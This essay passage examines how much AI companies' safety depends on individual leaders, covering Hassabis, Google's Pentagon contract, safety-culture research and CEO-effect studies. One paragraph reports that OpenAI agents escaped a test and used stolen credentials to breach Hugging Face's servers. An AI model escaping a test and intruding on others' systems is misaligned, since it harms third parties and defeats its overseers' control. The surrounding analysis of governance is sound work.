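Hassabis did not run Google's cloud business, so colleagues may have overruled or bypassed him while those contracts grew. But that would not explain why he co-wrote the February 2025 announcement of the new principles. When Perrigo asked whether he had compromised to build advanced AI, Hassabis said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not win, and that rival models were now freely available to anyone. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

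Turner objects that this is not a principle, since a principle is a commitment made in advance so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later. The two men disagree about how a leader should make decisions, as well as about weapons. If a leader's job is to weigh each case, as Hassabis believes, then the system is working as intended when he drops an outdated exclusion. But to someone who had relied on the exclusion, it makes no difference whether Hassabis sincerely changed his mind or gradually adopted his employer's view. Both possibilities are part of *m* in the first section's model, the chance that a sitting leader stops supporting a safeguard. On the best reading of the public record, Hassabis still had influence in 2025 and used it in favour of the change.

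### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and other AI companies promised governments that they would be open about how they assessed the dangers of their most advanced models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short summary about three weeks later and a fuller account in late April. In August, 63 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its promise. They wanted Google to set a deadline for future reports, to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to say which outsiders had tested it.

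Google said it was keeping its commitments. It had called the March release experimental, and it said the model had gone through rigorous checks, including tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Seoul promise set no date for reports, so Google could argue that it had kept to the wording. Nothing suggests that it released the model untested, and the harm was probably only that outsiders had to wait several weeks to check Google's work.

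The episode still counts against relying on the leader, because Hassabis had far more control here than over military sales. DeepMind built the model and wrote the report. No public evidence shows him asking for an earlier report, or Pichai overruling him. He probably never used his influence on the question, either because he thought the delay was acceptable or because he was busy with other things. He was also under pressure to release quickly. Five months after ChatGPT came out, he told Mallaby that "this is wartime", according to *Book review*. A leader with hundreds of decisions to make will let some of the smaller safeguards slip, and a simple rule can easily protect those. For example, a requirement to publish the report on the day of release would not have depended on Hassabis's judgement.

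### Turner and the Pentagon contract

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in response the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Turner spent the next two months trying to stop Google from accepting similar terms. Senior managers told him not to worry, because the leadership cared about these issues too and would not sign. He wrote a memo arguing that they were wrong, but as far as he could tell it persuaded none of them. Trust in a leader has an easily overlooked drawback here, since people who feel sure the leader will refuse have little reason to prepare for the leader agreeing.

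Turner's plan also relied on an individual. He judged that Google could withstand the resignation of a hundred engineers but not the loss of Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to resist the deal. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and the *New York Times* reported that the signatures of Google staff had made some officials more hesitant about relying on the company. So one senior person's action had some effect, though it did not last.

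Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that would advise on sensitive contracts. Turner describes how it would work:

1. The chief scientist appoints the body, and the cloud business gets two of its seven seats.
2. The body can delay a contract by at most ten days.
3. It gives its advice privately to the chief scientist and to Pichai, who may overrule it.
4. A yearly report tells all of Google's AI staff when that has happened.
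5. Anyone who wants to dissolve the body has to give notice and disclose any breaches it has found that remain unresolved.

The proposal is a compromise between relying on a trusted leader and adopting a binding rule. It relies on one person's good judgement at the start, then makes later retreats visible without forbidding them. On 1 April Turner sent it directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to junior colleagues, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. When he pressed the senior staff for a decision, they stopped replying.

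Google signed the contract on the afternoon of 27 April (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). According to its text, Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. Lawyers interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought this wording did not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, said that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use, and that OpenAI's contract seemed to offer more protection. Turner left on 9 June. Others resigned over military work later in the year, including DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori, whose departure Biddle reported in October in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

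Google defended the contract in a memo telling staff that it "proudly" works with the US military, and a spokesperson repeated the company's opposition to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). Google could also point to its withdrawal in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg and cited in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* show that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

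The drone decision is the best evidence that judging cases as they arise can work at Google, but the April contract makes such judgements much rarer. Reviewers can examine the stated purpose of a drone contest and reject it. Once Gemini is running on a classified network, Google cannot see what the Pentagon asks it to do, so later cases will not come up for the discussions Hassabis wanted to be part of.

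Turner thinks Dean never threatened to leave, because a serious threat from him would have won at least some binding terms. This is a reasonable guess, but only a guess. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, so a threat might have forced Google to choose between the whole contract and its chief scientist, and Google might have chosen the contract. Dean left in August to found a company. Turner credits him with honouring his pledge, but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure with the contract.

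Hassabis is publicly known only to have passed the proposal on. He may have argued against the deal in private and lost, but it seems more likely that he accepted it, since he had spoken a year earlier about the need to work with governments. In that case nobody outvoted him, and a colleague who trusted him because of the 2018 pledge was relying on a position he no longer held.

Anthropic's refusal supports the case for trusted leaders, and Turner himself says that ethics won there. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ran the whole company, and its limits were written into an existing contract that the Pentagon had once accepted. In April 2026 Hassabis, by contrast, answered to Pichai, and DeepMind's old promises bound no customer. The comparison suggests that a leader's convictions protect best when the leader has the final say and the limits are already in a contract.

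### Hassabis asks for an outside referee

In July 2026 Hassabis published a plan for an AI standards body that would answer to the US government. He modelled it on FINRA, the private watchdog that American brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, companies would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. If the tests proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Independent members would hold a majority on the board, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

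This looks like a reversal, because he had said that safety was not about governance structures. He had proposed three independent members out of nine for DeepMind, and now he wanted a majority to be independent. A board of experts that has to order a slowdown while companies are racing each other will face the kind of crisis in which he expected boards to fail. The plan takes account of his worry about setting limits too early, since the body would regularly update the benchmarks that determine which models it covers.

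But Hassabis had favoured outside rules for some time. In February 2025 he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach. By 2026 he had become willing to start with one country. He can also, without contradicting himself, reject a structure that restricts DeepMind alone and support one that binds its competitors equally, because a shared rule does not disadvantage the company that obeys it.

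Hassabis has therefore changed his view only in part. He no longer thinks the good judgement of each company's leader is enough to decide when a powerful model is safe to release. But during the voluntary stage of his plan, any of those leaders could still decline to take part in the tests, and a company might avoid testing altogether by using a model only internally. He has not proposed anything comparable for decisions inside a company. His standards body could have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release, but it would have had no say over the Pentagon contract, which concerned what a customer may do with a model Google had already released.

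## The case for relying on staff and culture

Employees do nearly all of an organisation's safety work. An engineer decides whether to investigate an odd reading, and a manager several levels below the chief executive decides whether the engineer has time to do so. Few of these decisions reach the chief executive, and no rulebook covers them all. A chief executive who wants to skip a test also needs staff to go along with it, and they can refuse. Some people therefore argue that what trained staff do by habit, and what they refuse to do, matters more than charters or leaders.

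The difficulty is that leaders hire, promote and dismiss those people, so the habits may not survive a leader who does not share them.

### How a leader's convictions become habits

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, first published in 1985. He thought of culture as a set of assumptions that a group has learned while solving its problems and teaches to newcomers as the right way to think. Staff learn what a leader really believes mainly by watching what the leader does. The later editions of the book list six things they watch:

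1. what the leader regularly pays attention to, measures and controls;
2. how the leader reacts to a crisis;
3. what the leader funds;
4. what the leader teaches, and does in person;
5. whom the leader rewards;
6. whom the leader hires, promotes and forces out.

Schein thought mission statements, procedures, rituals and company stories were secondary, and reinforced a culture only when they agreed with the leader's conduct. If a chief executive praises caution in speeches but promotes the managers who launch fastest, staff will learn to launch fast.

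Schein also thought that the founder creates the culture in a young company, whereas in a mature one the established procedures and stories limit what later leaders can do. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a culture to outlast its founder. But a successor has the same six tools, and the last is especially powerful because it changes who the staff are. Schein's account therefore suggests that a hostile leader could undo a safety culture, but that doing so would take years.

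### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described five habits that such organisations share. Staff treat small failures as warnings, distrust simple explanations, watch the work itself closely and practise recovering from surprises. They also defer to expertise, which means that in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

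The most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck can halt flying without asking a superior. Weick and Sutcliffe retell the story of a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders diverted the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended him in a ceremony on deck. Everyone watching learned that reporting an expensive mistake was safe, which is how Schein's mechanisms are supposed to work.

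The culture on aircraft carriers survives even though captains and much of the crew move on every two or three years. This is only limited evidence that culture can do without a particular leader, because the Navy trains each new captain in the same habits as the last, and hardly any of them would have wanted to abolish the culture. The sailors' power to halt flying is also partly a rule, and a captain who punished people for using it would have to answer to superiors.

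Another weakness of the research is that the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records. The record of the US nuclear forces also looked excellent, but *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes a long series of near-accidents there. Carrier crews at least get rapid feedback from thousands of landings. An AI company testing for a danger that has never occurred gets much less practice, so its staff may have the right habits but not know which signals matter.

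### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

The best-known case of a leader building a safety culture is Paul O'Neill at Alcoa, the American aluminium company. He became chief executive in 1987 and told investors at his first presentation that he meant to make Alcoa the safest company in America. Aerossurance's *The Power of Safety Leadership*, which draws on Charles Duhigg's book *The Power of Habit*, quotes one investor who left to tell his clients to sell their shares at once.

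Six months later, a newly hired worker climbed over a safety barrier to free a jammed machine, and its arm killed him. O'Neill called in the plant's executives within 14 hours, and they spent much of the day reconstructing the accident. Two managers had seen the man cross the barrier and had not stopped him. His training had not made clear that nobody would blame him for a breakdown, and the machine had no sensor to shut it off when someone stepped inside. O'Neill told the executives that both he and they had caused the death through a failure of leadership.

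Within a week Alcoa had repainted the safety railings at its plants and written new policies. O'Neill invited workers to phone him at home if managers ignored their safety suggestions. He also refused to set a safety budget, because he wanted people to fix hazards when they found them. According to Duhigg, the head of a business unit had to report every injury to O'Neill within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent a repeat. To do that in time, unit heads had to build better lines of communication with the factory floor. In 1996 O'Neill dismissed a senior executive who had failed to tell headquarters that fumes had made workers ill at a plant in Mexico.

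The usual measure of Alcoa's progress is its lost-workday rate, the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers each year that keep someone off work for at least a day. The commonly quoted figures are 1.86 in 1987, about 0.2 in 2000, when O'Neill retired as chairman, and 0.125 in 2012. By then Alcoa had had two more chief executives, Alain Belda from 1999 and Klaus Kleinfeld from 2008.

| Injuries with days off work, per 100 full-time workers | Alcoa | US private industry |
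|---|---|---|
| Early figure | 1.86 (1987) | 3.0 (1992) |
| 2000 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 2012 | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Fall from early figure to 2000 | 89% | 40% |
| Fall from 2000 to 2012 | 38% | 44% |

An industry trend cannot explain most of the improvement under O'Neill, even allowing for the different starting years. After he left, Alcoa's rate fell about as fast as the national one. It was a ninth of the national rate in 2000 and an eighth in 2012. Keeping that lead for twelve years suggests that Alcoa had changed in some lasting way, but the continued fall does not show that its culture was still getting stronger.

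Changes in reporting could account for part of the gap. If a company gives an injured worker a desk job the next morning, the injury no longer counts as a lost workday, and such light-duty cases became more common across American industry during the 1990s. Regulators also rewrote the recording rules in 2002. Alcoa bought and sold businesses throughout the period and employed many people abroad, so any comparison with the national rate is rough. Light duty could plausibly make a large improvement look very large, but it probably could not produce a ninefold lead by itself.

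Alcoa is weaker evidence on key-person dependence than on leadership. Belda, who succeeded O'Neill, had been his deputy and kept safety as a stated priority, so the programme did not pass to an opponent. O'Neill also gave up little in the end by taking his stance on safety, because Alcoa's annual profit was five times larger when he left than when he arrived. An AI company's leader who delays a model while competitors launch theirs may have to give up much more.

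### Managers' commitment and its critics

Studies of many workplaces don't depend on one famous case. They usually measure safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much safety counts where they work. *Leadership in safety critical industries* (Lowe, Hayward and Branford, 2016) reviewed this research for Sweden's nuclear regulator. In one study, workers who felt supported by their organisation and got on well with their supervisors talked more about safety. This went with stronger commitment to safety, which predicted fewer accidents. A study of soldiers found that supervisors' conduct shaped the safety climate, which predicted injuries. Another study, of several nuclear plants, linked senior managers' commitment to lower accident risk.

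There is much less evidence on chief executives themselves. Lowe and colleagues note that few studies examine how the leadership style of top managers affects safety, although accident inquiries regularly blame those managers. Managers in power generation are also divided. When researchers asked 200 of them which level of management to work on for the greatest effect on safety, 47% chose supervisors, 42% senior managers and 11% site managers. Most of the findings are also correlations. Workers at a plant with few accidents may credit their managers with a commitment to safety that had little effect on the accident rate.

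Culture may not be able to replace a leader. The review quotes the psychologist Rhona Flin's view that safety culture is "determined by perceptions of management commitment to safety". If she is right, a culture partly reflects the current managers and will fade once staff notice that the commitment has gone. A training programme for aircraft mechanics followed this pattern. The mechanics were enthusiastic at first, but within months they were angry that their leaders had not supported them in using what they had learned. A similar programme at Continental Airlines did well under a senior executive who sponsored it persistently.

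*Safety Leadership* (Hummerdal, Dahlström and Dekker, 2012), an earlier study for the same regulator, disputes the whole approach. It criticises the assumption that "the leader knows best" and must get employees to behave. It treats employees as the main source of safety and argues that leaders should give skilled people the room to do a job safely. It also describes leadership as a relationship, so a leader's success depends partly on what followers do. This usefully corrects the O'Neill story, which gives O'Neill more credit than the workers who telephoned him with ideas. But the study argues mostly from theory, and its position still leaves leaders with a good deal of power, since they can withdraw the room they give.

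The blog post *Organisations are Social Institutions* (2022) goes further and calls it "utter nonsense" that a company is one new executive away from starting again. It argues that people organise precisely so that one person's departure does not disrupt them, and that executives often complain that they cannot change the culture. It adds that companies tend to replace an executive with someone who thinks the same way. This last point weakens the argument, because like-minded successors do not test a culture. Alcoa's improvement under O'Neill would also be hard to explain if chief executives had so little influence.

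Many safety managers hold the opposite view. An editorial in ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, describes an unnamed organisation that began a programme after a fatal accident to make it easier for staff to disagree with their bosses. Its head supported the programme and had two hours of private coaching a month. His successor replaced scores of senior managers, dismissed the outside advisers and decided that engineering would solve the problems. The details closely match NASA's change of leadership from O'Keefe to Griffin. The programme had improved survey scores, but it was too new for many of its habits to have formed. Together with Alcoa's 13 years under O'Neill, this suggests that the age of a culture matters a great deal. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both have grown so quickly that many of their staff are new.

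### What staff can stop at an AI company

Employees of an AI company can refuse a task, object to it inside or outside the company, or resign. A refusal stops the work only if the company cannot easily find someone else to do it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Eight years later, about 250 of Turner's colleagues petitioned against the Pentagon deal, but Google signed it anyway. Staff have most power when many of them agree and the company badly needs them. They do not always use that power to restrain a leader. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used it to help bring Altman back.

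That power may also shrink. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the leading companies are racing to build AI that can improve itself. As they automate more AI research, a chief executive will have fewer people to persuade, and a company could lose the protection that reluctant staff provide without dismissing anyone.

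A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how exposed individual employees already are. In July, a swarm of the company's AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published its findings in late August. By 2 October, the press was reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers and that some sensitive material may have gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

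The Associated Press set out both accounts a week later, in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had already given their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of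 its short-term interests.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has good reasons to control what its staff share with outsiders, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. In either case, colleagues will draw conclusions from a dismissal, as Schein's sixth mechanism predicts. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement. A researcher who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk by agreeing with METR in advance, and in writing, on what staff may share, so that staff could rely on a rule as well as on the company's culture.

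### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for a total of three years, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a public warning that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Stanciuc adds that their researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

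Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. His reply shows that Anthropic's culture in September 2026 allowed a senior employee to say something very damaging about the company, but not that he could have stopped a launch. Neither his statement nor Coxon's resignation is publicly known to have delayed one.

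A month later Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged others to follow Coxon. In an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he was inviting readers to help LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI.

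The main objection to Bengio's advice is that a culture can be lost when the people who hold it leave. In an invented example, 40 people in a team of 100 would refuse to sign off an unfinished test. Each year 30% of these people and 10% of their colleagues leave, and only one in five of all the replacements would refuse. After three years about 21 of the 100 would still refuse, and in the long run about eight. If everyone left at the same 10% rate, about 35 would refuse after three years. A culture can therefore fade without anyone deciding to weaken it, and hiring matters as much as departures.

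Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, makes a strategic case against resigning from AI companies. He would prefer a worldwide pause, but if governments don't agree to one, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over less careful competitors lasts, perhaps two to six months. They would spend that time on safety research with very advanced AI, then release their systems just before the others caught up. The plan requires good safety teams at the leading companies, which mass resignations would break up. It also requires leaders who will really give up their lead, so it depends on a few key people at its most important point.

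Douglas, in contrast, thinks too many people already prefer to work from inside. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (2026), he argues that money and status pull the AI safety community towards the companies. The community's largest funder has never directly paid for campaigns for a pause, he writes, and junior researchers hesitate to criticise companies they may want to join. People who stay therefore have personal reasons to believe that staying is right. They may still be right, but those personal reasons make it worth asking what they have prevented.

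The choice also depends on the person's job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, so his departure took nothing directly from Anthropic's safety team. Benton's departure did, but he was going to METR, where he can examine several companies and no AI company's chief executive can dismiss him. Someone who is the only person checking a dangerous capability probably does more good by staying, if managers act on the results.

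Employees who stay at a company protect people only if they are still willing to refuse unsafe work. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and kept working. Parekh's *AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report that, by late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. These employees could agree before the next launch which missing test or ignored warning would make them refuse to work on it. A chief executive would find it much harder to replace fifty employees who had agreed on the same condition than to replace one objector.

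## How much changes when the leader changes

Dependence on a leader is a serious problem only if leaders make a real difference. If a company would behave much the same under any plausible chief executive, it loses little when a cautious one retires, and nobody needs to constrain their successor. Researchers have argued about the size of this difference for more than fifty years. They have mostly studied profits and economic growth, because companies and governments publish those figures every year.

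### Dividing up the variation in profit

One approach is to compare the profits of many companies over many years. Some years are good for everyone, some industries earn more than others, and some companies do well for decades whoever runs them. Researchers allow for these influences one at a time. If profits are still consistently higher or lower than expected while a particular person is in charge, they attribute the difference to that person. The "CEO effect" is the share of all variation in profits that they attribute to individuals in this way.

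Quigley and Hambrick (2015) did this in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* for 1,015 American companies in 30 industries, covering 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. Their results for return on assets (a company's profit divided by the value of what it owns) were as follows.

| Share of variation in return on assets | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
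| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Company | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Chief executive | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

The chief executive's share doubled. Multilevel modelling, which accounts for how chief executives are grouped within companies and companies within industries, gave higher figures, rising from 13.8% to 22.9%. Quigley and Hambrick suggest the share rose because investors began to demand bolder strategies, markets moved faster and companies had more options, such as moving work abroad. They also cite earlier findings that chief executives matter more in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones, and more in the United States than in Japan. On that evidence, the leaders of American AI companies should matter more than most chief executives.

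The unexplained share doubled as well. If much of it is luck, some of that luck will have occurred during one leader's tenure and may look like the leader's doing.

### How luck can look like leadership

Suppose a coin toss decides each year whether a company earns $10 million more or $10 million less than expected, and its chief executives have no influence. If each serves two years, about a quarter will average $10 million above expectations, a quarter will average $10 million below, and half will come out even. The variance (the average squared distance from what was expected) is 100 for the yearly results and 50 for the chief executives' averages, so an analyst who credits each person with their average result would conclude that chief executives explain half the variation in profit. If each served ten years, good and bad years would mostly cancel out, and the apparent effect would fall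 to a tenth. In general, luck alone produces an apparent effect of 1/*n* when everyone serves *n* years.

In 2014, Markus Fitza used real company records to show that chance can look like a CEO effect. He first found that chief executives seemed to explain 17.7% of the variation in profits. When he replaced every profit figure with a random number and repeated the analysis, they still seemed to explain 13.3%. He concluded that only about 4 to 5% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

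Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the experiment and found an apparent CEO effect of 11.0% in random numbers. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly results, so pure noise should on average produce an effect of (3,627 − 1,399) / 20,348, or 10.9%. When they applied a standard statistical correction for this, the effect disappeared in the random data, but 13.0% remained in the real data. Multilevel modelling gave 0.1% for the random data and 21.8% for the real data.

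Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. The objection is serious because the standard correction deals only with luck that changes every year, and luck often lasts longer. A high oil price, for example, can lift an oil company's profits for five years and make whoever is in charge look talented.

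Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, found a way to allow for lasting luck:

1. They measured how well the identity of the leader explained the results.
2. They shuffled the order in which each organisation's leaders had served, keeping the length of each person's tenure.
3. They measured again how well the leaders, now in the wrong order, explained the results.
4. They repeated this many times and checked how often the shuffled order did better than the real one.

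When Berry and Fowler put American mayors in a random order, the mayors still seemed to explain 61% of the variation in employment across cities, and the true order did no better than chance. They also tested nearly 600 large American companies on nine measures, including profitability, investment and debt. Chief executives had a statistically significant effect on only one, the amount of cash the company held. With nine independent measures, there is a 37% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant by luck. The method did detect effects of sports coaches and national leaders, so it can find large effects.

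Judging one person takes a long time, as coaching records show. Adam Walsh had the best first season of any coach in American professional football history, with the Rams in 1945. Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which coaches made no difference, and in 62% of them at least one coach had a first season as good as his. Using only a coach's first four seasons, they could not confirm that any coach was better than average. A company's board that judges a chief executive on three or four years of profits has similarly little evidence.

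More recent work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. *The “CEO in context” technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) broadly confirmed an earlier and much larger estimate in a bigger sample. *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* (Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt, 2023) allowed for profits that persist from year to year and argued that the recent very large estimates are spurious, but it also rejected the claim that the effect is close to chance. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could predict profits they had not seen, and found that knowing who the chief executive was added little to knowing the company. But the sample had only 1,779 chief executives for 1,245 companies, so knowing the company often meant knowing who ran it.

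The average effect on profit is probably more than a few per cent, and anything above about a fifth looks too high. Even a small effect would not show that leaders lack power, because these studies compare only people who got the job. Berry and Fowler point out that careful hiring may produce chief executives who all perform about equally well. In the first section's model, a small effect may mean that successors rarely disagree (a low *d*), but it is little evidence of what a successor who did disagree could remove (*r*).

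### Absences nobody planned

Companies rarely change leaders at random. A board tends to dismiss a chief executive after bad years, when profits are often about to recover anyway, and the successor gets the credit. The board may also have decided on a new strategy and hired someone to carry it out. Politics has the same problem, since voters are more likely to remove a government during a recession. A sudden illness or death is better evidence of a leader's effect because its timing has little to do with how the organisation was doing.

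In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched Denmark's national patient records with the chief executives of 12,753 companies between 1996 and 2012. They compared each company's results in a year when its chief executive was in hospital with its results in other years under the same person. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of the average. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager fell ill.

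The results held when the researchers looked only at illnesses that doctors do not link to stress, which makes it less likely that trouble at work had made people ill. They also held for the deadliest diseases alone, for which few people would put off treatment until business was slow. A ten-day hospital stay also usually means a much longer absence from work. Employees who spend only four to six days in hospital miss 39 working days that year, compared with seven for those who stay healthy.

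*Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an earlier version of the study, explained why it did not rely on chief executives' deaths. Chief executives died in only 0.2% of the company-years examined, but were hospitalised in 6.5%. Deaths are also concentrated among older chief executives at older companies, and they do not always harm the company. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) found that the deaths of old chief executives tend to increase shareholder value, and concluded that many chief executives reduce it.

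The Danish results are strong evidence that chief executives do useful work, at least in medium-sized companies. They provide less evidence about how much a leader's convictions matter. A company whose chief executive is in hospital for ten days keeps the same leader and priorities, so nobody is likely to abolish a safeguard in the meantime.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office to estimate how a change of national leader affects economic growth. Among the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, they identified 57 who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They left out assassinations, which may have political or economic causes. For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before and after, and checked whether the change was unusual for that country. They estimated that replacing an average leader with a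 clearly better one (one standard deviation better) raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986.

After a leader's death, growth was about as likely to fall as to rise, so the typical change was close to zero although many individual changes were large. Jones and Olken also ran their test on dates five and six years before each death and found nothing unusual, which suggests that the deaths caused the changes. Berry and Fowler point out that an unexpected death might disrupt an economy even if the old and new leaders were equally good, but Jones and Olken found similar results when they skipped the first year or two of the new government.

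The effect came from autocracies, where a leader one standard deviation better added about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. It was especially strong where the autocrat faced no legislature or political parties. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, but they had only 22 deaths to study there and could easily have missed an effect. Berry and Fowler, who used every change of leader, also found little evidence of an effect in democracies, but they cite another study that found leaders mattered at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. Bennedsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in business, with large effects in family companies and in companies that had no board.

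This is encouraging for supporters of binding rules, because leaders seem to matter most where the fewest people can stop them. But the comparison is only suggestive, since countries without legislatures differ from others in many ways.

### From profit to safety

All of these studies measure profit or growth, and a leader's influence on safety could be larger or smaller. It might be larger because a chief executive could easily close a testing team in an afternoon but can't order customers to buy more. Berry and Fowler's results for American state governors fit the idea that leaders matter most for what they directly control. Governors had no detectable effect on incomes or jobs, but they differed in how much revenue they raised, and they seemed to account for about 18% of the variation in property crime. Jones and Olken likewise found that inflation, which governments influence through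 monetary policy, changed after the deaths of autocrats.

Social responsibility, which covers the treatment of workers as well as charity and the environment, is closer to safety than profit is. *The CEO Effect* (AOM Insights, 2023) reports that chief executives account for nearly a third of the variation in how companies handle social responsibility. That figure comes from the same kind of calculation as the studies of profit, so part of it may be due to luck.

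Research on injuries and accidents has looked more at the pressures on leaders than at who they are. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell by 11 to 15% after private equity firms bought American companies and took them off the stock market. One explanation is that managers no longer had to meet investors' expectations every quarter. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) gives that explanation some support. It found that injury rates were 5 to 15% higher at companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. In the first group, staff had heavier workloads and managers had cut discretionary spending.

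Pay may have a similar influence. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) followed 386 chief executives of companies that make food, drugs or medical devices. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options later had more product recalls. Stock options reward executives when the share price rises but do not penalise them when it falls. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives. These are correlations, and a board that wants to take risks may both pay in options and choose a bold chief executive. Still, the findings suggest that a company can become less safe under the same leader if the pressures on that leader change.

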